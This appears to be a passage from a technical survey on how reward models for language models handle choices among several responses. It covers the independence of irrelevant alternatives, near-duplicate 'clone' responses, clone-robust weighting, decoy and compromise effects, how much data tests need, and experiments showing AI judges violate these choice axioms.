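Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, allow for such relations by giving the options correlated normal noise. Their model has an average score for each option and a table of variances and correlations. They remove the ambiguities that no choice data could settle by making the averages sum to zero, dropping any variation common to all options and fixing the total variance. They assume that the remaining variation has the maximum number of dimensions, one fewer than the number of options. Even then, with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise rates.

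In the simplest case, all the averages are zero, so every pairwise rate is 50% whatever the correlations. We can recreate the opening example with normal noise. Let a person's total be $Z$ for response a, 0 for b and $-Z$ for c, where $Z$ is a normal random number. Either a or c then always has the highest total. This noise has too few dimensions for the paper's assumptions, but adding a little extra variation fixes that, and b is still almost never the first choice.

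Adding first choices from sets of three removes the ambiguity in this model. The argument starts from an identity that holds for any population of rankings:

$$P(i \text{ above } j \text{ above } k) = p(j,k)-P_{\{i,j,k\}}(j).$$

For three responses $i$, $j$ and $k$, the pairwise rates and first-choice shares together give the share of people with each order. Everyone who prefers $j$ to $k$ either ranks $j$ first or has the order $i,j,k$, so the share with that order is the share who prefer $j$ to $k$ minus the share who rank $j$ first. In the opening example, the share with the order a, b, c is 50% minus 0, or 50%. In the group where all six orders are equally common, it is 50% minus 33%, or 17%.

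Under the normal model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these shares determine the averages and correlations for three options, and that the results from different triples can be combined into one model for all the options. Their estimation method uses only some of the triples, and the number it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

The step from three options to larger sets relies on the assumption of normal noise. Without it, choice rates from sets of three don't determine choice rates from four. Suppose that people order b, c and d at random, while a third of them rank a first, half rank it third and a sixth rank it last. Every pairwise rate is 50%, and each response gets a third of the first choices from every set of three. From all four, a gets 33%. If instead a sixth of people rank a first, half rank it second and a third rank it last, the rates for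 pairs and triples stay the same, but a's share of the four falls to 17%. The softmax would predict 25%. Data on triples still narrow the range, since the pairwise rates alone would allow a's share to be anything from 0 to 50%.

A model with different types of user leads to a similar result. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known response features, such as relevance and style. The weights differ between people, and each person chooses by a softmax over their own rewards. The aim is to recover the distribution of weights across the population.

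One pairwise comparison per person does not determine the choice probabilities over larger sets, even with infinitely many people. If half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pairwise rate is 50%, no matter how strong the preferences are. Choices from three responses can distinguish such populations. For example, if length is the only feature, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for the brief, medium and long answers, the medium answer gets about 5% of first choices when the weights are 3 and −3, 24% when they are 1 and −1, and 33% when nobody cares about length.

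Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues showing that one choice from three options per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people, enough variation in the features, and some further mild conditions. The theorem also assumes that each person chooses according to a softmax and that the reward is linear. If people instead tend to discard the worst answers one by one, for instance, the recovered weights could be wrong.

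The proof that pairwise rates are insufficient covers the case where each person makes one comparison. Several votes give more information if we know that the same person cast them. With length weights of 3 and −3, about 45% of people would pick the long answer over the medium one and the medium one over the brief one. If nobody cared about length, only 25% would.

### What disagreement can mean

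Anonymous votes also don't show why people disagree about a single pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes pairwise data as encoding a conditional preference distribution, which is in effect the pairwise rate for each prompt and pair of responses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider three explanations for a rate of 50%: half the people may firmly prefer one response and half the other, everyone may waver between the two, or everyone may consider them tied and pick at random because the form requires an answer.

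Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from disagreement with other causes. If people waver, one person's two answers differ as often as answers from two different people, which is 50% of the time here, whereas they never differ if the group is permanently split. In general, the gap between the disagreement rate across people and the rate within one person measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Letting people declare a tie or abstain reveals the hidden ties directly.

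These results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent once we know their underlying preference. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it for consistency would make a passing whim look like a firm preference. The model also treats forced answers to ties as fair coin flips. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their theory. With 512 anonymous votes per pair, a rule that used only those votes identified the source of disagreement with close to chance accuracy. Only a rule that also had both repeated votes and the option to abstain reliably identified all three sources.

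*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows a related problem when people's preferences differ in strength, which is that the average reward in a mixed population can't be determined from anonymous pairwise preferences. If 75% of people mildly prefer A, with a reward gap of 1, and 25% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 5, then A wins 55% of the votes even though B has the higher average reward.

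Knowing that people's disagreement is lasting doesn't determine the first-choice shares either. In both the opening group and the group with all six orders equally common, each person would always give the same answer to a given pair. Repeated votes on each pair would therefore be identical in the two groups, even though b gets no first choices in the opening group and a third of them in the other. To tell the groups apart from pairwise votes, we would have to record how the same person votes on different pairs. Those records would show that everyone in the opening group who prefers b to a also prefers c to b, which is why b is never anyone's first choice there.

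## Near-duplicate responses

The best-known objection to Luce's choice axiom came within about a year, in the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu imagined a listener choosing among one recording of a Debussy quartet and two of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven 60% of the time and has no preference between the conductors. Under the choice axiom, the odds among the three are 3 to 2 to 2, so the Debussy gets 3/7 of the choices, or 43%, and the two Beethoven recordings together get 57%. Adding a second recording of the same symphony therefore changes the predicted majority choice from Debussy to Beethoven.

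Economists usually retell the story with buses. Half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times. Drivers have no reason to change, so we would expect 50% to drive and 25% to take each bus. But the axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses also tie, so each option gets a third. This means a third of the drivers would switch to a bus, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color.

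Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied the objection to text in *RLHF and IIA*. In their example, the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half of people love dogs, and the other half love cats and have no preference between "cat" and "feline".

| | "dog" | "cat" | "feline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, either model | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Three messages, softmax | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
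| Three messages, dog lovers and cat lovers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, adding "feline" splits the cat lovers evenly between two words and changes the odds of "dog" over "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. The softmax's error grows with the number of rewordings. With "dog" and fifteen ways of saying "cat" in the candidate set, it gives "dog" about 6% of first choices, though half the people still want it.

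Pairwise votes can't reveal the problem in this example, because all three pairs split 50–50, just as they would if the third message were "rabbit" and people ranked the pets at random. Changing the shape of the noise wouldn't help either, because the noise isn't independent. Anyone who likes "cat" more than most people do will also like "feline" more.

One reply is that "cat" and "feline" are a single option, which we should count once before applying the axiom. Debreu anticipated this reply and asked how far we can redefine the options to suit the axiom before it becomes a tautology. This problem is harder for text than for buses because responses can be more or less similar. Two answers may differ by a synonym, an extra example, or a caveat that changes the advice for some readers, and the axiom doesn't specify when they become separate options.

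### How larger sets can reverse the scores

Xu and colleagues (December 2023, revised February 2024) studied how such choices affect a reward model that assumes IIA. Their population has two types of people, each with a matching kind of message. Each person values every message of their own kind at 1 and every other message at 0, and picks at random among the messages they like best. One of their examples is political commentary with conservative and liberal readers.

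Suppose 60% of people prefer the first kind of message, and everyone chooses from the same three messages, two of the first kind and one of the second. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so the first-choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To match these shares exactly, a softmax must score the second kind higher by ln(4/3), about 0.29. If people instead choose between one message of each kind, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the softmax must score the first kind higher by ln(3/2), about 0.41.

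People's tastes are the same in both cases. But a reward model fitted to choices from the set of three would predict that the second kind wins 57% of pairs, when it actually wins 40%. A language model trained to maximise that reward would write only the second kind, which a minority of people prefer.

Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for sets of three or more messages drawn at random from the starting language model. Some of these sets contain both kinds of message. If the first kind's average share of the messages in those sets is larger than the share of people who prefer it, then with enough data the tuned model almost never produces the first kind.

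When all candidates have equal scores, the softmax predicts that people choose the first kind in proportion to its share of the candidates. If people choose it less often than that, training lowers its score, even if they still choose it most of the time.

In the simulations, the starting model produces the first kind of message 80% of the time, and 60% of people prefer it. In a pair that contains both kinds, the first kind's share is always 50%, below the 60% who prefer it, so pairs give the right order. In mixed sets of four, its share averages 66%, above 60%, and the order reverses. This failure is therefore more likely when the starting model already writes mostly what people like.

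The first kind nearly disappears because, in their training objective, the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters less as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the output would still move in the wrong direction, but not necessarily as far. They also prove that the same failure occurs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

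In some applications, people often choose from more than two responses. For example, software may suggest several replies to a customer service agent, who picks one or writes another. The developers can then train on those picks.

### A test with two chatbots

Xu and colleagues also tested the prediction on generated text, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, while GPT-4 tended to add information about Oppenheimer. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one response from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second.

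GPT-4 stood in for the human annotators, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both formats, so the additional GPT-4 responses took votes almost entirely from other GPT-4 responses. In the sets of four, the GPT-3.5 response got about 30% of first choices and each GPT-4 response about 23%. A softmax fitted to those shares should rank the GPT-3.5 response first.

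The reward models, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, behaved as predicted. On 1,000 test pairs with one response from each chatbot, the model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated annotators about 70% of the time, which is about what it would get by always favouring GPT-4. The model trained on sets of four agreed less than 50% of the time, so it must have favoured GPT-3.5 in most of the pairs.

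The experiment shows that the reversal can happen in a neural reward model, but gives little evidence of how often it happens in practice. The results come from a single prompt, though Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results. A language model made all the choices, following instructions that specified exactly two tastes. The mix of responses also favoured a reversal, since GPT-4 supplied 75% of the candidates in each set of four but its responses were chosen only 70% of the time.

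Their explanation of the result contains a slip. They write that, under IIA, going from one informative answer to three would raise the chance of choosing the concise answer from 2/5 to 2/3. It would instead lower that chance to 2/11, because the odds of choosing the concise answer over each informative one would be 2 to 3.

### When the number of wordings sets the probabilities

Xu and colleagues describe a second failure, which can occur with pairwise data alone. It affects methods that use the language model's log-probability for a message as that message's reward. One of these, inclusive learning, aims to make the model's output reflect the variety of people's preferences. In the example where 60% of people prefer the first kind of message, the model should write that kind 60% of the time.

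When each pair contains one message of each kind, the first kind wins with odds of 3 to 2. Training therefore makes each message of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each message of the second. Suppose the first kind has 10 equivalent versions and the second has $M$. The total weights are 10 × 1.5 for the first kind and $M$ × 1 for the second, so the model writes the first kind with probability

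$$\frac{15}{15+M}.$$

This is the intended 60% when $M$ is 10, but it falls to 13% when $M$ is 100 and to 1.5% when $M$ is 1,000. As $M$ grows, the model writes what the minority wants more often, only because there are more ways to word it.

Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an idea that takes ten words to express, and 40% prefer one that takes a thousand. The longer idea has far more equivalent wordings, so a model trained this way would tend to express it. They prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains a model to give the chosen message a higher probability than the rejected one. They did not test the length prediction on a real language model.

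The same arithmetic applies to any method whose target is a plain softmax of rewards over all possible responses, including Xiao and colleagues' preference matching. A reward gap of ln(3/2) again gives odds of 15 to $M$. The standard RLHF target doesn't have this problem because it also weights each response by its probability under the starting model. Different wordings of an idea share that idea's starting probability, so their total doesn't depend on how many there are. For example, with the same reward gap, if the starting model writes each kind half the time and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, the tuned model writes the first kind 60% of the time whether the second has ten versions or a million.

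### What pairwise training avoids

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the most common approach, which fits a reward model to pairs and then trains a language model to maximise the reward. In their two-type population, the first kind of message beats the second 60% of the time, and two messages of the same kind tie. Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all these rates exactly, however many versions of each message there are, so maximising the reward correctly favours the first kind.

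They suggest that developers who collect choices from larger sets could convert them into pairwise choices, which might be more robust. But counting each choice as one win over every rejected response does not fix their example. In the set of three, the message of the second kind has a share of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each, so it beats each of them with odds of 4 to 3, and the fitted scores are the same as before. Community Alignment, where people choose from four responses, could have this problem whenever some of the four are near-duplicates.

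Full rankings would avoid this problem. Everyone in the majority would rank both messages of the first kind above the third message, so each would beat the third 60% of the time.

Voting theorists have long studied the same problem. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. Zimmerman and Dunne together received 61% of the votes cast for the three candidates, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 39%.

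In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as a group of candidates whom every voter ranks consecutively. His requirement, independence of clones, is that adding or removing a clone should not change whether any given candidate outside the group wins, or whether someone from the group does. Berker and colleagues mention that Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

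Voters may prefer one clone to another. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. They argue that this matters more for chatbots than for restaurants, since chatbot responses may often be very similar.

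Pairwise training is not fully immune to clones. If every pair of responses gets the same number of judgments, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses by Borda count, which is the sum of a response's pairwise win rates against all the others. Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count "badly violates" independence of clones.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, and three types of people, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. The first type ranks the responses a, b, c, the second c, a, b, and the third b, c, a. Each person chooses by a softmax over their own rewards, with rewards that make the favourite ten times as likely to be chosen as the second choice and a hundred times as likely as the third. The last column of the table shows what happens when the candidate set also includes an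 exact copy of c.

| | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Win total | Win total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 64% | 45% | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| b | 36% | – | 64% | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| c | 55% | 36% | – | 0.91 | 1.41 |

Adding the copy of c moves the highest win total, and so the highest reward, from a to b. Comparisons with c now count twice, which helps b because b usually beats c and a usually loses to c.

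This can happen only when the rates don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly. If they did, the copy would get the same score as the original and the old scores would still fit, apart from a small effect of any penalty on large scores. In this example, the three responses beat each other in a circle, so no set of scores fits all the rates exactly, and the best fit depends on how often each comparison is counted.

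### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

Tideman's definition of clones requires everyone's full ranking, which pairwise datasets don't contain. Procaccia and colleagues instead define closeness by distance. For texts, this could be the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that similar texts get similar lists.

A method for learning rewards is called robust to approximate clones if, whenever someone adds a response close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same reward and the rewards of all the existing responses hardly change. More precisely, for any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta$, there must be a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one keeps the difference between their rewards, and the change in each existing response's reward, within $\delta$.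 The definition assumes enough data for the observed pairwise rates to equal the true ones.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test, as the example with a copy of c shows. Merging exact copies before training would fix that example, but exact copies are rare in generated text. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give each response $i$ a weight $w_i$, equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $i$ than to any other candidate. The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

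$$-\sum_{i\neq j} w_i w_j\,p(i,j)\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i r_i^2.$$

The last term, with strength $\lambda$, penalizes very large scores. Responses in a crowded region have small weights, so a cluster of rewordings counts for about as much as a single response in the same place. The resulting scores rank responses by a weighted win total. If c and its copy share c's old weight, comparisons with the two together count only once, and a still ranks first.

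Suppose the possible responses fill a square, with candidates at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the (1,1) response at (0.9,1), the first two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025, but their total of 0.42 is close to the original's previous weight of 0.375.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator gives similar rewards to similar responses. They compare the fits before and after adding the near-copy. The weights of the other responses change only slightly, the near-copy and the original together have roughly the weight the original had before, and both have almost the same pairwise rates. The two losses are therefore almost the same, and so are the scores that minimise them.

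Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that these weights can jump when a near-copy becomes an exact one, and that neighbours can get very different weights. In the square, for example, two nearly identical responses get weights of 0.395 and 0.025. This may not matter with plenty of data on both, but when data is limited, a few judgments about one wording could outweigh many about the other.

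They also show that no method of weighting can satisfy three reasonable requirements together: symmetrically placed responses get equal weights, the total weight of a cluster stays steady when copies join it, and nearly identical responses get nearly equal weights. Suppose three responses form a tight cluster and a fourth is far away, so the cluster should get half the total weight. If its members are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, they count as copies and get 1/8 each, while the third gets 1/4. This is true however small the cluster is, so nearly identical responses can have very different weights, which violates the third requirement.

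Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of annotators whose tastes followed the same circular pattern as in the a, b, c example. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used these three topics, and another of the same size added restaurants as a near-copy of food. With ordinary training, adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted method, the average rewards stayed roughly the same.

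The test was built to produce the problem, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common clones are in practice. They point out that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might cover several topics at once. Their theory also assumes many judgments for every pair, but in this test, as in much real preference data, each response appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first so that each group has enough data, although some groups could then be near-copies of each other.

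The guarantee also depends on choosing the right measure of distance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but they do have to specify when two responses count as close. Embeddings may not match people's judgments of closeness. Two solutions to an equation that differ only by a minus sign could have very similar embeddings even though one is right and the other wrong. Developers must also define the space of possible responses. The Paris test used a high-dimensional cube, much of which may not correspond to any real text.

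Even with a perfectly clone-robust reward, a softmax can still give the wrong choice probabilities. In the pet example, robustness means that "dog" keeps its score when "feline" is added, and that "cat" and "feline" have equal scores. But a softmax over three equal scores gives "dog" a third instead of half. If we also use the weights inside the softmax, with 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 each for "cat" and "feline", the shares become the correct 50%, 25% and 25%.

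Later work has extended the theory of clone-robust weights more than it has tested them on reward models. Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed theirs mainly for combining the tasks in a benchmark. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) applies such weights to synthetic feeds of posts, including one where an attacker adds 20 variants of a single post. All three researchers who proposed the weighted reward method co-wrote the survey by Halpern and colleagues, which reports no test of the method with human annotators. Language models made all the choices in the Oppenheimer and Paris experiments, so neither shows how people divide their choices among similar answers.

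## Whether people choose from sets as their pairwise choices predict

A direct test of whether pairwise choices predict choices from larger sets must offer the same options in pairs and in larger sets. IIA requires the odds between two options to be the same in both. Regularity is weaker and requires only that adding an option never raises the first-choice share of an existing one. It holds in any population where each person chooses by a fixed ranking, because anyone who picks A from a larger set would also pick it from any smaller set that includes A. Results that violate IIA but not regularity rule out the softmax, but differences between people's fixed rankings could still explain them. No mix of fixed rankings can explain results that violate regularity.

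### Three effects of a third option

The similarity effect, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, generalizes Debreu's objection. A new option takes choices mainly from the options that resemble it, as "feline" does from "cat". No existing option's share rises, so regularity holds.

In the attraction effect, described by Joel Huber and colleagues in 1982, adding a decoy to a choice between a target and a competitor raises the target's share, say from 50% to 60%, which violates regularity. The decoy is worse than the target in every respect that matters, but not worse than the competitor in every respect. For example, the target might be an accurate but long answer, the competitor a shorter but less accurate one, and the decoy an answer that is even longer than the target and slightly less accurate.

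In the compromise effect, an option gains share relative to a rival when a new option makes it the middle choice. For example, a medium-length answer might be chosen half the time when paired with either a brief answer or a long one. If 40% of people choose it when all three are offered, and 30% choose each of the others, its odds against each rival have risen from 1:1 to 4:3. This violates IIA, but a population of people who each choose by their own ranking could still produce these shares. In a stronger form of the effect, the middle option's share among all three is higher than its share in a pair, which also violates regularity.

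| Effect | What the new option does | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Takes choices mainly from options like it | Fails | Holds |
| Compromise, weak form | Raises the odds of the middle option | Fails | Can hold |
| Compromise, strong form | Raises the share of the middle option | Fails | Fails |
| Attraction | Raises the share of the option that dominates it | Fails | Fails |

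These effects can make the softmax err in opposite directions, so no simple correction could remove the error. When half of a group wanted brevity and half wanted detail, the medium answer got no first choices, although the softmax gave it a third. A compromise effect would instead raise the medium answer's share above a third.

### How well the attraction effect replicates

The attraction effect would be the most serious problem, because it rules out both the softmax and the population of rankings, but it is also the most disputed. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied how people saw the options in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, a study whose design the journal accepted before anyone collected data. The effect appeared across the conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options on the screen and on whether numbers or graphics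 described them, but not on whether the display grouped the information by option or by attribute.

Results are weaker when people judge what they see, such as the size of a shape. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the effect as robust for choices based on value but inconsistent for perceptual ones, where some studies have found it reversed. Ibarra and Suri (2025), in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, tried to replicate a decoy effect that other researchers had reported in rhesus monkeys and found no reliable bias.

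It is hard to say which of these cases chatbot responses resemble. People choose them for their value, but a long answer doesn't come with separate scores for accuracy and brevity. A decoy can work only if readers notice that it is worse than another answer in every respect, which is easier when they are comparing scores than when they are comparing long answers.

### Every subset of five options

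Most demonstrations of these effects use one pair and one set of three, chosen to produce the effect. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, instead collected choices from every possible set of two or more options. They used 32 topics, including pizzas, colours, travel destinations, phone plans and marijuana policies, each with five options and therefore 26 sets. In August 2017, 1,042 Canadian adults each chose from one set per topic, so about 40 people chose from each set. Because nobody saw two sets from the same topic, nobody could remember an earlier choice among the same options and repeat it, which is a problem when one person answers many versions of a question.

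They measured the evidence for each condition with a Bayes factor, which here is the probability that the condition holds after seeing the data, divided by its probability before. If a condition had a 10% chance of holding before and a 30% chance after, the factor would be 3.

For most subjects, the data either slightly favoured regularity or were inconclusive, and the same was true of the full set of conditions for a population of rankings. The evidence from any one subject was weak, but Bayes factors multiply across subjects, and the combined evidence supported both regularity and the full set. For example, 32 factors of only 1.5 would multiply to more than 400,000.

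The choice axiom was not among the seven conditions tested, but two of its consequences were. One is strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on pairs alone, which the data strongly supported for some subjects and strongly contradicted for others. The other, the multiplicative inequality, connects pairs with larger sets. For three options it requires

$$P_{\{i,j,k\}}(i)\;\ge\;p(i,j)\,p(i,k).$$

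Any model with a fixed score and independent noise for each option satisfies this inequality. If $i$ beats $j$, its noise was probably high, so it is more likely than usual to beat $k$ as well. The group split between brevity and detail violates the inequality. The medium answer wins half of its comparisons with each alternative, so it should get at least a quarter of the first choices, but it gets none.

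McCausland and colleagues found moderate evidence for the inequality on some topics and very strong evidence against it on others. The probability that it holds was close to zero for three of the 32 topics: which city is furthest north, which flight itinerary to take and which future payment to accept. The softmax and every other model with independent noise are wrong for those three topics.

The results favor a population of rankings over the softmax. But while a population must satisfy regularity if every person in it does, it can also satisfy regularity when some people don't, because one person's violation can cancel another's. The statistical model also started from the assumption that choices from different sets are related much as they would be in a population of rankings. Some of the subjects were designed to produce the three context effects, but McCausland and colleagues left the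 search for those effects to later work.

The softmax may still be a good approximation for the many subjects whose choices satisfied the multiplicative inequality. Satisfying it isn't strong evidence for the softmax, because a model with normal noise would pass the same test. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) compared models on a range of choice datasets and found that a mixture of a softmax and a fixed best choice fitted better than the softmax alone.

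### How much data a test needs

With 40 people per set, a single comparison of odds can fail to detect even a large violation. Suppose 40 commuters choose between a car and a red bus, splitting 20–20, and 40 others choose among the car, the red bus and a blue bus, splitting 20–10–10. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus have doubled, as in Debreu's objection. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about a quarter to a more than fivefold rise, so the data are also consistent with no change. Detecting a 10% change in the odds would take over 4,000 people per set. Luce made a similar calculation in 1959 and concluded that a test with one pair and one set of three would need thousands of choices.

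A test that covers every set is much harder still. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved that the number of choices any such test needs to keep its worst-case error low grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the total size of all the sets in the test. A pair adds 2 to $d$, and a set of sixteen adds 16.

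When the test covers all possible sets, $\sqrt d$ is 724 for 16 options and about 24 billion for 64. These figures show how fast the required sample size grows, but they aren't sample sizes themselves because the limit also includes a constant. The requirement grows this fast because a violation may consist of a single wrong share in a single set, so a test that must catch every violation can't skip any set.

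For pairs alone, $\sqrt d$ rises only from about 15 to about 63. In the design described earlier, which compares each of fifteen new answers with a baseline and then shows all sixteen together, $d$ is 46 and $\sqrt d$ is about 7. Seshadri and Ugander proved that no test can do better than their limit, but they did not prove that any test achieves it.

A test on a few chosen sets can still be useful. One clear failure refutes the axiom as a general rule, and a developer who always shows people four responses doesn't need to know how they choose from larger sets. But a pass covers only the sets tested. The result also depends on the statistical method. Seshadri and Ugander recount that, in simulations, the standard tests from the 1970s and 1980s often rejected IIA in data generated by a softmax, even with very large samples, and often failed to reject it in data from other models.

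Testing whether choices fit a population of rankings is also computationally hard, because 25 options have about $10^{25}$ possible rankings. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) cut the time for one such test from 57 hours to about 25 minutes. The data came from a pilot study of choice overload, the tendency to fall back on a default when there are too many options. Regularity fails if adding options makes more people take the default.

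They also repeated the test on random subsets of twelve options plus the default. The evidence against a population of rankings was usually weaker in these subsets than in the full data. Experiments with five options, like the one with 32 subjects, may therefore miss violations that appear in larger sets.

### When language models choose from a list

Language models can make hundreds of thousands of choices cheaply, which removes much of the sampling problem. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls, in which Jev classified texts, such as messages to a bank, rather than judging responses.

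For each text, they took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option. Even a news topic unrelated to the text, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the odds between the first two by 20–25%, after allowing for random variation between calls. These shifts went in both directions, so the average change was only about 3–5%. IIA was therefore roughly right on average for unrelated options, but unreliable for any particular text.

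Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label gave a sharper test:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 66% | 34% | – |
| Three options, choice axiom | about 49% | about 26% | about 26% |
| Three options, observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as "dog" does in the pet example. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, so Jev did not treat the two as fully equivalent. The error also grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, the odds between the original two labels typically differed from their pairwise value by a factor of two to three.

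Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then normalises the scores. Its odds barely changed when they added options. A reward model followed by a softmax also scores each response independently, so its output satisfies IIA automatically. This stability comes from the formula and is no evidence that the people or models who supplied the judgments choose that way. Here it also came with a larger drop in accuracy. On the harder texts, when the extra options came from other subjects, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 75% with two options to 58% with 255, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%.

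Some language models break regularity too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and found that removing a rarely chosen answer changed the odds between the others. In its illustration, a model gives "very important" a share of 84% when "not at all important" is on the list and 75% when it isn't. No population of rankings allows an added answer to increase another answer's share.

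*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compromise effect mainly in GPT-4, when the models chose among job candidates. The attraction effect depended on the decoy's qualifications. For a mechanical engineering job, GPT-4 showed no effect with the first decoy tested, so testing only one decoy can give a misleading result.

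Chang, Saito and Zhu also applied their test to choices made by GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Neither model's choices fitted any population of rankings, though DeepSeek's came closer. The two studies used different statistical tests, so these results don't show that the models are less consistent than the Canadian participants.

### The same responses in pairs and in lists

The experiments most relevant to reward modelling would show judges the same responses in pairs and in larger sets. A few recent studies have done this with AI judges.

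Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o to compare responses in pairs and also to rank all seven responses to a prompt at once, for 1,000 prompts. The rankings agreed with GPT-4o's own pairwise judgments about 86% of the time, and about 82% when it had to write out every pairwise preference before ranking. These figures measure how often two responses keep the same order in a list. They don't test the choice probabilities that the softmax also predicts, because the odds between two responses can change a great deal without changing their order.

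*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used Llama-3 models to judge chatbot responses in sets of three, first A and B with C, then A and B with D. When C or D came last in the set, replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When C or D came first, the figures were 13.5% and 17%. Under IIA, this replacement shouldn't change which of A and B is preferred, but some reversals may come from near-ties, where a tiny shift is enough to change the order.

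*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful controls. The researchers asked five AI judges to pick the best of three images for each of 300 prompts, using the three that people had ranked highest. They then added a fourth image that the judge considered worse than the top two, both when rating it alone and when comparing it in pairs. They repeated this with up to fifty such images, one at a time, and counted the sets where the winner depended on which one they added.

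The winner changed in 34–46% of sets, depending on the judge. Fifty nearly identical copies of a single bad image, used as a control for noise, changed the winner in only 9–18%. The two rates differed by 22–31 percentage points for every judge. In one example, a judge confidently picked A from three images, then picked B with near certainty once the bad image was added. B's share must have risen, so this violates regularity as well as IIA.

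The fifty attempts were a search for images that change the result, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary added image would change it. A single bad image changed the winner about as often as a single near-copy or a plain grey square. The judges were also sensitive to the order of the images. With eight images in a list, one judge changed its top pick in 62.5% of groups after a reshuffle.

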